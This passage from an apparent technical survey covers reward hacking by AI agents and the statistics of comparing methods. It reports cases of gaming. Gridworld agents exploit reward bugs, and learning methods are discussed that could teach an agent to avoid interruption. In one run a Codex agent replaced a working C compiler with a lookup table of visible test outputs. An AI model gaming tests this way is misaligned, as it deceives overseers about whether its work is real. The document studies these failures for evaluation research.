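In the boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so stepping back and forth on one tile earns as much reward as sailing around the track. The performance function instead measures the agent's progress around the track. In the tomato garden, the agent earns reward for every tomato that appears watered, but stepping onto a bucket tile makes them all look watered. The performance function counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

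Leike and colleagues trained two agents, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but neither did well on the hidden performance functions that differed from it. This was expected, since training gave the agents no information about those functions.

A2C learns how good its actions are given the way it actually behaves, including its random moves, while Rainbow learns how good they would be if it behaved ideally afterwards. In one environment, drinking whisky earns 5 points but makes 90 per cent of the agent's later moves random, so the agent takes much longer to reach gold worth 50 points. A method like Rainbow's underrates this harm because it assumes ideal moves after the drink.

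Learning like Rainbow's can have the advantage instead when somebody interrupts an agent by overriding its actions, because it is unaffected by the interruptions, while learning like A2C's may teach the agent to avoid them. The whisky environment has no hidden objective, so an advantage there reflects the learning method and not a better understanding of the designers' wishes. Because A2C sometimes failed to learn, Leike and colleagues also dropped the worst quarter of each agent's 20 runs, which favours the less stable agent.

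In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of the environments to four language models from 2025. The models saw the grid and the available moves but no description of the goal. In the tomato garden, the models' ranking by visible reward was the exact reverse of their ranking by hidden performance.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
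| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The first three hidden scores are close together, so only the last model's lead is clear. The reversal also did not recur in the other four environments with a hidden objective. In two of them, the models ranked the same on both scores, and in the other two, the rankings differed only by a swap of two adjacent models.

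A high hidden score did not always mean that a model had understood the task. In an environment with an off-switch, the best model walked into the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for an object to collect. The performance function rewards agents that do not avoid interruption, so the mistake earned a high score. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible reward. Training raised that reward but did not improve hidden performance and sometimes lowered it.

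Learning the reward from preferences does not remove the problem, even in a simple environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a tomato-garden experiment in which the true reward counts only the first visit to each plant. After 1,800 comparisons, many of which favoured visiting more plants, the learned reward function gave the agent a reward every time it entered a plant's cell. The agent then stayed in a single cell and collected the reward repeatedly. As further comparisons arrived, its true performance fell and recovered several times.

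## Coding agents that see some tests and are scored on others

Programmers check code with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the output with the correct one. A coding agent is a language model that writes a program, runs the tests and revises the program until they pass. The share of tests passed is a proxy with fixed error, because running the tests again will not reveal a fault that none of them covers. Several benchmarks from 2026 measure this error by showing agents one set of tests and scoring their programs on another.

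### Visible features, hidden combinations

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI, 2026) gives coding agents 30 tasks, each to build a complete system. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for a common data format, to about 110,000, for an operating-system kernel. The agent receives a written specification, some skeleton code and a visible test suite. A second test suite is hidden from it.

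Each visible test checks one feature, while the hidden tests combine several. In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test may contain a single query that does all three. For a program $c$ with visible pass rate $s_{\text{val}}$ and hidden pass rate $s_{\text{test}}$, the benchmark reports

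$$\Delta(c) = s_{\text{val}}(c) - s_{\text{test}}(c).$$

Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. It is calculated the same way as inflation. But a held-out set usually comes from the same source as the selection set, whereas these hidden tests are deliberately different from the visible ones.

The experiments covered about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, which ran several other companies' models. In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so their visible scores were too close together to rank them. Their hidden scores differed widely, and weaker models scored much lower.

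The gap tends to grow with task size. Its 90th percentile, which one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's lines of code (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the connections between features, which increase faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. The visible test suites barely grow, averaging 53 tests for the short tasks and 54 for the long ones.

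Code size accounts for about a fifth of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.21). Size also correlates with other properties of the tasks. Seven of the nine tasks below 10,000 lines use Python, while none of those with 25,000 lines or more does. The hidden suites range from 299 tests down to 11 on the database task, where each test counts for 9 points.

### Keeping the program with the best visible score

In these experiments, an outer loop selects which program the agent revises next. Zhao and colleagues compared three such loops. Linear always revises the latest program and outputs the last one. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps the program with the best visible score. AIDE, the tree search from the MLE-bench experiments, goes back to the highest-scoring program and can start several branches.

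No loop was best for every agent. With Claude Code, all three led to gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. With Codex, AIDE gave the best hidden score and Autoresearch the largest gap, which suggests that keeping the best visible score can widen the gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap and the lowest hidden score.

Selecting on the visible score went wrong in one Codex run, where the task was to write a C compiler. During the search, the agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that compiled nothing and instead looked up results in a 2,900-line table, which the agent had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. This version passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it.

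The typical gap stayed above zero as searches ran longer, and the largest gaps often grew. The typical gap stayed flatter with Autoresearch than with the other two loops, so the evidence against keeping the best visible score is mixed. A gap can also grow while programs improve, if the hidden score rises more slowly than the visible one. On the compiler task, some programs had a gap of zero because they did not work at all, so a small gap does not show that a program is good.

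An obvious remedy is to show the agent tests that combine features. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and hardly changed on several others. They argue that better tests help if the agent could already build the combinations but had no reason to, and that where the combinations are hard to build, more tests only add demands the agent cannot meet.

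Another benchmark includes the consequences of selection in the score itself. Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, gives agents 24 hours for each of 29 machine-learning research tasks. An agent can submit as often as it likes and receives a validation score each time. Whenever a submission beats the best validation score so far, the benchmark also scores it on hidden tests. With $r_i$ for the hidden reward of the leading submission during interval $i$, $\Delta t_i$ for the interval's length and $T$ for the total time, the agent's score is

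$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_i r_i\, \Delta t_i.$$

Unlike a best-visited score, $r_i$ can fall, because a submission with a better validation score may do worse on the hidden tests. Early progress counts for more, so the ranking depends on the length of the run. GPT-6 Astra had the higher hidden reward for about the first three hours, and Claude Fable 5.1 did better after that. Models that submitted more often did not score higher on the hidden tests.

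### Fast kernels in slow training runs

The Weco team studied the same problem on smaller programs in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of the SpecBench paper. The agent started from working code and tried to improve it over 100 steps. The team counted a case as reward hacking if the visible measure improved and the hidden one did not.

In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the agent had to speed up a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one calculation on a graphics processor. The visible measure was the kernel's speed when run by itself, and the hidden measure was the training speed of a complete model that uses the kernel. Another ten tasks were ALE-Bench contest problems in areas such as scheduling and packing, with a few visible instances and a full hidden set. The visible measure improved without a gain on the hidden one in 73.8 per cent of the KernelBench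 optimisations and 46.8 per cent of the ALE-Bench ones.

The table shows each model's results without any countermeasure. The mean gap is the visible improvement minus the hidden one, both relative to the starting code.

| Model | KernelBench, rate | KernelBench, mean gap | ALE-Bench, rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% | 0.96 | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 0.77 | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 0.70 | 33.3% |

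GPT-5.1-Codex has the lowest rate on KernelBench, but the largest mean gap there and the highest rate on ALE-Bench. The models' order in the last two columns is the reverse of their order in the first. The ALE-Bench rates are uncertain by 6 to 19 points, so the last column is weak evidence about the models. Even on KernelBench alone, though, which model is worst depends on whether one compares rates or mean gaps.

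The team also asked the models to review their own searches for signs of exploitation. On KernelBench, reviews after a randomly chosen 15 per cent of steps reduced the average rate from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent, but reviews after 10 or 20 per cent of steps did not reduce it. It is hard to see why only the middle setting would work, so chance may explain part of the improvement. Reviewing every new best result lowered the rate on KernelBench to 59.1 per cent but raised it on ALE-Bench from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

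This way of counting can classify honest work as reward hacking. If a kernel takes up 2 per cent of the training time, doubling its speed cuts the total by only 1 per cent, and ordinary variation in timing can hide that gain.

The rate also depends on how often an agent succeeds on the visible measure. The share of KernelBench tasks with a proxy gain but no real gain rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps to 57.8 per cent after 100. Part of this rise could come from tasks that could not be counted after 10 steps because the agent had not yet made a proxy gain on them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing the rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests. Otherwise, the paper notes, a model that fails every visible test would seem never to hack.

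### A research agent that rewrites itself

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that the rate fell across successive versions of an agent selected on hidden scores. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a set of tasks, sees only visible scores, and returns one solution per task. The outer loop rewrites the agent's own code and keeps the new version if the solutions it returns have a better average score on hidden data.

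In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The team then measured reward hacking on KernelBench, which the loop had not used to select rewrites. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a model that uses it.

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| After rewrite 47 | 39% | 15 |
| After rewrite 85, the final agent | 32% | 12 |
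| Weco's agent built by people | 39% | 15 |

These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because the definition of reward hacking changed and the agents had 20 steps instead of 100. A kernel now counts as reward hacking if it is more than 1.02 times as fast when run by itself, but in training it either loses more than half of that speedup or crashes. The final agent's lead over the one built by people is only three pairs, and pairs that share a kernel are not independent. The rate is calculated over all 38 pairs, so an agent that produced fewer fast kernels would also have a lower rate.

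Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is a fixed instruction in the final agent's prompts, which reminds the model that a hidden private set will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. If that instruction caused the decline, anyone could add it to another agent without any self-improvement. The final agent also has a rule against lucky scores, which penalises each candidate by its distance from the median of the leading ones. The team replayed the rule and found that it had never changed the agent's choice. The penalty leaves the order of the candidates unchanged, as shrinkage does when all scores are equally noisy.

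Selecting on hidden data changed which rewrites were accepted. Across three runs of the system, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current agent on the visible score, so a loop that used that score would have preferred them. But the hidden average itself becomes a proxy once it is used to choose among a hundred agents, so its rise from 0.703 to 0.778 is probably somewhat inflated. The team also tested the final agent on four other benchmarks, where it beat the starting agent and matched or exceeded the one built by people.

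### Other causes of a gap

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective by exploiting its omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The lookup table clearly fits this definition. But a program can also pass the visible tests and fail hidden ones because the agent tried to write a general solution and made mistakes, or because the hidden tests are harder or check different behaviour.

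Zhao and colleagues answer the last of these objections through the benchmark's design. They write that the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification and the visible tests, and each task comes with a reference solution that passes both suites. A program that meets the specification should therefore have no gap.

*Relic* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, gives a useful criterion for checking such a claim. A benchmark may hide test instances but not requirements. For example, if the specification asks for a program that reads all valid JSON files, the hidden tests can fairly include new JSON files but not files in another format. Most of SpecBench's feature combinations seem fair by this standard, since someone who asks for a database expects to use its features together.

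The compiler task is a less clear case. Of its 299 hidden tests, 61 check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as ones that define a variable twice. The 46 visible tests cover features such as arithmetic, pointers and functions. A compiler that compiled every valid program correctly but accepted every invalid one would pass every visible test of those features and have a gap of 20 points. Zhao and colleagues regard error detection as a core part of the C language, and a user would certainly want it, but calling its absence reward hacking stretches the term a long way.

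Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines, under human supervision. The target was a different test suite, not SpecBench, yet the compiler passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 per cent of its hidden ones. In nearly all of its roughly 50 failures, the compiler accepted an invalid program. On valid programs alone, the gap between its visible and hidden pass rates would be close to zero.

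Zhao and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking of the other test suite, which contains no invalid programs. The compiler's 14.5-point gap is also a rough baseline. It was developed without SpecBench's visible tests, so that much of another compiler's gap need not come from exploiting them. The median gap of AIDE's compilers was 55 points, so most of it remains to be explained. The baseline is probably too low, because 150 of the hidden tests come from the suite that guided the compiler's development.

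Combining features also makes a test harder, even if it adds no requirement. Suppose a program handles each feature correctly in 98 per cent of cases, and each hidden test needs five features to work at once. If the faults are independent, the program passes $0.98^5$, or about 90 per cent, of the hidden tests. Ordinary bugs therefore produce a gap of 8 points between single-feature tests and hidden ones. This effect is too small to explain the worst cases, such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones.

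That database had different faults. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the parts did not share information about tables and columns. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking in this case, and they found this sort of failure far more often than deliberate exploits, which were rare. The design of the visible tests may have encouraged separate parts, or the agent may have been unable to design a coherent system, but the gap between visible and hidden test scores is the same either way.

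For the same reason, the finding that weaker models have larger gaps is weak evidence of how prone they are to hacking. When every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100 minus the hidden score, so the models with the largest gaps are the ones with the lowest hidden scores. Weaker models would probably do worse on difficult tests even without hacking.

Results on visible and hidden tests can differ even without any optimisation against the visible ones. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that, depending on the method, 5.6 to 18.8 per cent of programs that passed all visible tests failed hidden ones. In one condition the agent could revise its code after a failed test, but all 55 of its first attempts passed the visible tests, so it changed nothing. Five of them still failed the hidden tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating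 reward hacking* describes a similar problem in training experiments, where many apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

Inspecting the code gives more direct evidence. Khalifa and colleagues count a solution as a hack only if it copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that pass them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several detection methods with human review. A language model judging the code was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking also state whether the agent could see the tests or the scoring code, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

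The hidden score is enough for choosing between two agents, since a broken database is equally useless whatever the cause. The cause matters when deciding what to do next. Changing the visible test inputs at every run would stop an agent from passing them with a lookup table, but it would not help an agent that cannot connect the parts of a large program.

### An optimiser tuned on twelve functions

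In *Noisy Continuous Black-Box Optimizer Design*, a task from the benchmark RSI-Bench, the agent designs an optimiser to minimise ten-dimensional functions with 120 noisy evaluations per function. The agent can test its designs on 12 visible functions as often as it likes. The benchmark then runs the final version 20 times on each of 20 hidden functions from the same family.

The setup therefore has two nested proxies. The optimiser receives noisy values of a function, and the agent sees the optimiser's average performance on functions other than those used for scoring. The score uses true values, with a weight of 0.7 on performance during the run and 0.3 on the final result. Random search scores 0 and finding the exact optimum scores 1. The true values are those of the best point visited, so the score is open to the earlier objection that a user could not identify that point.

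RSI-Bench shows five runs, each by a single agent. The last column gives the number of hidden functions on which the optimiser scored zero because it ran out of its 120 seconds of computing time.

| Run | Main method | Visible score | Hidden score | Functions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CMA-ES with mirrored samples | 0.662 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 2 | Gaussian process built on the reconstructed function family | 0.773 | 0.563 | 0 |
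| 3 | CMA-ES with model-based screening | 0.629 | 0.439 | 6 |
| 4 | Gradient estimates from pairs of points | 0.289 | 0.288 | 0 |
| 5 | Standard Gaussian process | 0.397 | 0.159 | 12 |
| Reference | CMA-ES with fixed settings | 0.462 | 0.504 | 0 |

Run 2 scored 0.111 higher than run 1 on the visible functions but 0.104 lower on the hidden ones, so choosing between the two optimisers by visible score would have picked the worse one.

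Runs 3 and 5 also dropped sharply, but the time limit seems to explain this completely. If the hidden score is an average over 20 functions and six of them count as zero, the other 14 averaged 0.627 in run 3, almost exactly its visible score. The same calculation for run 5 gives 0.397, which matches its visible score to three decimals. Without the time limit, run 3 would probably have beaten run 2 as well. A large gap between visible and hidden scores can therefore come from slow code, without overfitting or an exploit.

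The hidden functions were slightly easier for the reference optimiser, which scored 0.042 higher on them with its settings fixed. Greater difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain run 2's drop of 0.210.

The agent in run 2 worked out how the benchmark generates its functions and built what it found into its model, including the typical width of the valleys and a preference for the centre of the search space. It then checked its decisions on new functions it generated itself and on an untouched holdout, and the results agreed. If its reconstruction was slightly wrong, the functions generated from it would share the error, so testing on them could not reveal it. Relying on knowledge of the function family does not always fail, however. The agent in run 3 also used such knowledge, restricting its search to the region where the visible optima lay, and its results carried over to the hidden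 functions it had time for.

Computing time may have affected run 2 as well. Its optimiser had a built-in limit of 0.27 seconds per run, which could have cut its calculations short if the scoring machine was slower than the agent's, but the published results don't show whether this happened. Either way, nothing suggests that the agent tried to cheat. Its task was to build an optimiser for this family of functions, and it tried to do that.

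The example has only one run per approach, so it cannot show that one agent or method is better. Its origin is also unclear, because the RSI-Bench website names no publisher and *RSI-Forge* (2026) cites RSI-Exam, a benchmark with the same subtitle, only by its web address. RSI-Exam appears to be the successor to RSI-Bench, with 88 active tasks and the same sealed final test. *Environments for Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, from Ancest, a company that builds training environments, presents its results and treats the difference between visible and hidden scores as one clue among several. It lists overfitting, stopping too early and using the budget in the wrong place as possible reasons for a poor result.

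## How to tell whether one method is really better

The RSI-Bench example had only one run per approach, so another run might have reversed the ranking of the optimisers. Any comparison of methods has this problem, even if the benchmark scores the true objective exactly.

### Where the variation comes from

A repeated comparison can give a different result for four reasons. The optimiser makes new random choices, such as its starting points. It receives different noise, which changes the path of the search. The benchmark may use different problems. And the final score may contain error, for example because a language model answers the same question differently each time.

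Suppose two methods each make $R$ independent runs on each of $P$ problems, and the benchmark scores every final answer $m$ times. The measured gap between the methods then has variance

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{P} + \frac{2\tau^2}{PR} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{PRm}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the standard deviation of the true gap across problems, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the final answers' true quality across runs on one problem, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error in one scoring.

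Noise-free scoring sets $\sigma$ to zero and changes nothing else. Noise the optimiser received during the search still contributes to $\tau$, because it influenced which answer the optimiser returned.

Scoring one answer many times has the same limitation. With $\tau = 4$ and $\sigma = 3$, a single run scored once has a standard deviation of 5 points. Scoring its answer 16 times reduces this only to 4.1, whereas averaging 16 runs scored once each reduces it to 1.25. More runs cannot make up for too few problems either. If $\gamma = 6$, a comparison on 20 problems has a standard error of at least 1.3 points when used to predict results on new problems, however many runs it includes.

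Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured $\tau$ and $\sigma$ for seven methods that improve AI agents by rewriting their prompts, notes or code. They made 1,030 independent runs and scored the result of each run up to 16 times. Depending on the method, model and benchmark, $\sigma$ was between 1.0 and 4.5 percentage points and $\tau$ between 0 and 12.3. They also collected 171 published results from nine papers. In these, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, but none of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run.

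An experiment by Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, shows how easily the two kinds of variation can be confused. AutoScientists is a team of AI agents that runs machine-learning experiments, in this case to reduce the loss of a small language model. The full system reached a loss of 0.9777, and a version that could not reorganise its teams reached 0.9794. Retraining the same programs with new random seeds (the numbers that start a random-number generator) gave a standard deviation of 0.0007, less than half the gap between the two versions. But another complete run of the full system ended at 0.9795, slightly worse than the restricted version. The variation between seeds measures how much the loss changes when the same program is retrained, not how much the agents' final programs differ between runs.

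*The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question about research ideas. AI agents wrote many independent programs for the same written idea. In 69 to 83 per cent of cases, a program had the same accuracy with all three training seeds. But accuracy varied between programs for the same idea, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so extra seeds would have revealed little about the idea.

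Ning and colleagues use a classical formula to divide the budget. In the present notation, if a new run costs $c_r$ and one more scoring costs $c_s$, the best number of scorings per run is

$$m^* = \frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_s}}.$$

With $\sigma = 3$, $\tau = 4$ and runs that cost 16 times as much as a scoring, this gives three scorings per run.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size. For a true gap of $\Delta$ and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, each method needs

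$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

independent runs, where $\alpha$ is the significance level and $1-\beta$ the power. At the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. If each method varies by 5 points and the gap is 2 points, the formula gives $2 \times 7.85 \times 25/4$, or about 98 runs per method. If 3 of those 5 points come from scoring error, as in the example above, noise-free scoring reduces $s$ to 4 and the requirement to about 63.

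Most comparisons use far fewer runs. With one run each, the better method scores higher only 61 per cent of the time. With ten runs each, the power is about 14 per cent, and the measured gap must exceed 4.4 points to be significant. A significant result in the right direction then overstates the true gap by a factor of more than two. This is another case of the optimiser's curse, because only large measured gaps pass the significance threshold.

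Using the same formula, Zeng and colleagues found that the median published lead of 3.4 points requires between 5 and 23 runs per method, depending on the benchmark. A lead of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, requires 181 runs per method. They also simulated results tables with one run per method. On Terminal-Bench, the top method in such a table was truly the best of the four 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

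### What shared seeds and problems can save

Pairing can reduce these numbers. If both methods run under the same conditions and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the difference within a pair has variance $2s^2(1-\rho)$, and the required number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\, s^2 (1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the example needs about 20 runs per method instead of 98. A paired $t$-test needs about two more, because it has to estimate the standard deviation.

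The correlation comes from whatever makes a run easy or hard for both methods. A shared seed can give them the same random version of a test function and the same starting points. If the starting points lie close to the optimum, both methods do well, and taking the difference between their scores cancels this luck. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) therefore recommends using the same seeds and initial designs for all methods where possible.

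Shared noise helps the comparison less as the search continues. At the starting points, both optimisers receive identical values. Once they choose different points, the same random number may change the value of a good candidate for one method and a poor candidate for the other, so it no longer helps or harms both equally. If the noise is fixed for each point, as in COCO's newer wrapper, different points have different errors even with the same seed. The remaining correlation between the two methods' results comes mostly from the shared problem.

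*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds that the benefit shrinks when two algorithms use their seeds for different random processes. Pairing is roughly as precise as independent runs when there is no correlation, and less precise when the correlation is negative. Researchers should therefore measure $\rho$ instead of assuming it, although a small pilot study gives an imprecise estimate. A measured correlation of 0.8 from ten pairs is compatible with true values from about 0.34 to 0.95, so the number of pairs needed could be anywhere from 5 to 65.

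### Mean, median, interquartile mean and average rank

A benchmark with several problems also needs a way to combine the scores, and the usual ways of doing this can produce different winners. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. The average rank is found by ranking the methods on each problem and averaging each method's ranks across problems. In this invented example, higher scores are better.

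| Problem | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 62 | 58 |
| 2 | 30 | 62 | 58 |
| 3 | 40 | 63 | 60 |
| 4 | 50 | 64 | 62 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 62 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 55 |
| 7 | 100 | 20 | 45 |
| 8 | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Mean | **57.5** | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Median | 50 | **62** | 58 |
| Interquartile mean | 50.0 | 54.3 | **57.8** |
| Average rank | 2.25 | **1.75** | 2.00 |

A has the best mean because of two perfect scores. B is narrowly best on five problems and very poor on the other three, but those three hardly affect its median. C is not best on any problem but has the highest interquartile mean.

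The mean is the right choice if the score measures something that adds up, such as money saved, and the problems represent the user's future work. The scores must be on a common scale, since otherwise the problem with the largest numbers dominates the mean. The median describes a typical problem but ignores how bad the bad cases are. The interquartile mean uses more of the data than the median and is less sensitive to extremes than the mean, but it would hide a method's bad failures on a fifth of all problems.

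Average rank needs no common scale, but it treats a lead of 1 point like a lead of 50. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) points out that it also gives the gap between first and fifth place the same weight as the gap between 21st and 25th. Average rank also depends on which other methods are included. If we add a fourth method that scores one point less than C on every problem, B's average rank becomes 2.13 and C's stays at 2.00, so C overtakes B although neither method's scores have changed. *fev-bench* (2025) shows that average rank always puts methods in the same order as average win rate, and prefers win rates because they also work for a single pair of methods.

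The summaries differ in real data from Ning and colleagues, who compared a program selected for its high score with new programs for the same idea. In one of two set-ups, the selected program was better by an average of 0.38 percentage points, but the median difference over the 18 tasks was only 0.03. In the other set-up, among programs that a language model judged faithful to the idea, one task accounted for 97 per cent of the total difference. Removing it lowered the average from 0.33 points to 0.01.

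Researchers should choose the summary and the weights before they see the results, because they could otherwise pick the ones that favour their own method. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026) gives each group of problems equal weight and notes that equal weight for each problem or each run may be right for other purposes.

### Tests, intervals and many comparisons

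Results of optimisation runs are often skewed by a few very bad runs, so many researchers use tests based on ranks. For paired results, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test orders the differences by size, adds up the ranks of the positive ones, and checks whether the sum is unusually high or low. For unpaired runs, the Wilcoxon rank-sum test orders all the results from both methods together. Very small samples cannot give a significant result. With five pairs, the lowest possible two-sided $p$-value of the signed-rank test is 0.0625, even if one method wins every time.

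A bootstrap interval shows how large the gap might be. To calculate it, a program draws problems at random with replacement until it has as many as the original set, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval. For B and C above, the mean gap is 8 points in C's favour, but the interval runs from about zero to about 19 points because the gap depends on just three problems. The program should draw whole problems, because an interval from resampled runs covers only new runs on the same eight problems.

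Comparing more methods raises the chance of a false alarm. Ten equally good methods form 45 pairs, and at the 5 per cent level an average of 2.25 pairs will show a significant difference. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* suggests starting with a Friedman test, which uses the ranks on each problem to check whether any method differs from the others, and then applying Holm's correction to the individual pairs. Holm's procedure compares the smallest of $k$ $p$-values with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value above its limit. With $p$-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three differences are significant.

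A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equally good. *When to Use Which?* (2026) compares optimisers for configurable software over 30 runs, using rank-sum tests with Holm's correction. It counts an optimiser as one of the best if no other is significantly better. In the earlier example, with a true gap of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5, this rule would count the worse method as one of the best about two times in three.

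### A significant difference may not matter

With enough runs, even tiny gaps become statistically significant. A measured gap of 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 5 has a $p$-value of 0.005 if each method has 10,000 runs, but few users would change their software for it. A more useful test is whether the whole interval lies above the smallest gap worth having, chosen in advance.

Large gaps can also be misleading. Zeng and colleagues examined cases where methods had improved agents by 10 to 40 points, far more than the variation between runs. For each case, they picked the one sentence of instruction that seemed most responsible and added only that to the original prompt. This recovered a median of 90 per cent of the gain. Typically the sentence suited a quirk of the scoring, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the scoring, the median gain of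 the same agents fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. More runs would not have revealed the problem, because the scoring error was the same in every run.

### Comparing a method with itself

One way to check a whole comparison procedure is to apply it to two copies of the same method. Any difference it then reports is false. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for language models that train on their own answers. Studies of such models increasingly count the individual problems a model learns to solve and those it can no longer solve.

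Researchers evaluated an untrained model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. Between the two runs, the model seemed to have learned six problems and lost nine. When they used 128 answers per problem and compared the success rates, it had learned none and lost one. Most of the false changes came from the way the server processed requests in batches, which can alter an answer even when the model always picks its most likely next word.

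Another common statistic counts problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and the trained model solved at least once. When the untrained model was compared with itself, it appeared to newly solve 7 of 25 problems, all by a single lucky answer. Requiring two correct answers reduced the false-alarm rate to zero in that comparison, but the rate was 5.8 per cent over 110 such comparisons. Xu and colleagues found that the estimated rate became stable only with about nine evaluations of the untrained model. These add little work in a study with many training runs, since each run starts with such an evaluation.

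Their replacement pools eleven evaluations of the untrained model and tests each problem separately, correcting for the number of tests. It detected no changes when they compared the untrained model with itself.

The study also shows why one training run is not enough to judge a method. One self-training method changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different seeds, so a researcher who had used only the first seed would have recommended it.

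For optimisers, the equivalent check is to run one optimiser under two names, with different seeds, and repeat the complete analysis many times. At the 5 per cent significance level, about one repeat in twenty should show a significant difference between the two.

### Comparing a tuned system with an untuned one

Tuning complicates the comparison further, because the tuned system was selected as the best of a set of candidates and the untuned one was not. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, SIREN, for such comparisons. After the search ends, SIREN randomly splits a fresh set of questions in half. It uses one half to give each remaining candidate a weight and the other half to score the weighted average, and repeats this ten times. The interval comes from a bootstrap over questions.

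SIREN was tested on mathematics and law questions with eleven models, four budgets and two tuning programs. With random search on mathematics, the best candidate's score, which is what is usually reported, exceeded the reference value by an average of 3.1 points. That score agreed with the reference on whether tuning had helped in only 21 of 44 cases, while SIREN agreed in 42.

However, the reference value uses SIREN's own weights, which only slightly favour better candidates. The weight of a candidate with score $s$, between 0 and 1, is proportional to $e^s$, so a candidate that is 10 points better gets only about 10 per cent more weight. The reference is therefore close to the plain average of the candidates, whereas most users would deploy the best one. Another method in the same experiment avoided reusing questions by picking the best candidate on one half and scoring it on the other.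 Its result was still 2.3 points above the reference. That leaves about 0.8 points for the optimism from choosing and scoring on the same questions, and the other three combinations of subject and tuning program give similar figures of 0.7 to 0.9.

SIREN's intervals also treat the list of candidates as fixed. They do not account for how the list might differ in another tuning run, so comparing two tuning programs still requires repeated runs.

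### PACE: a test inside the optimiser

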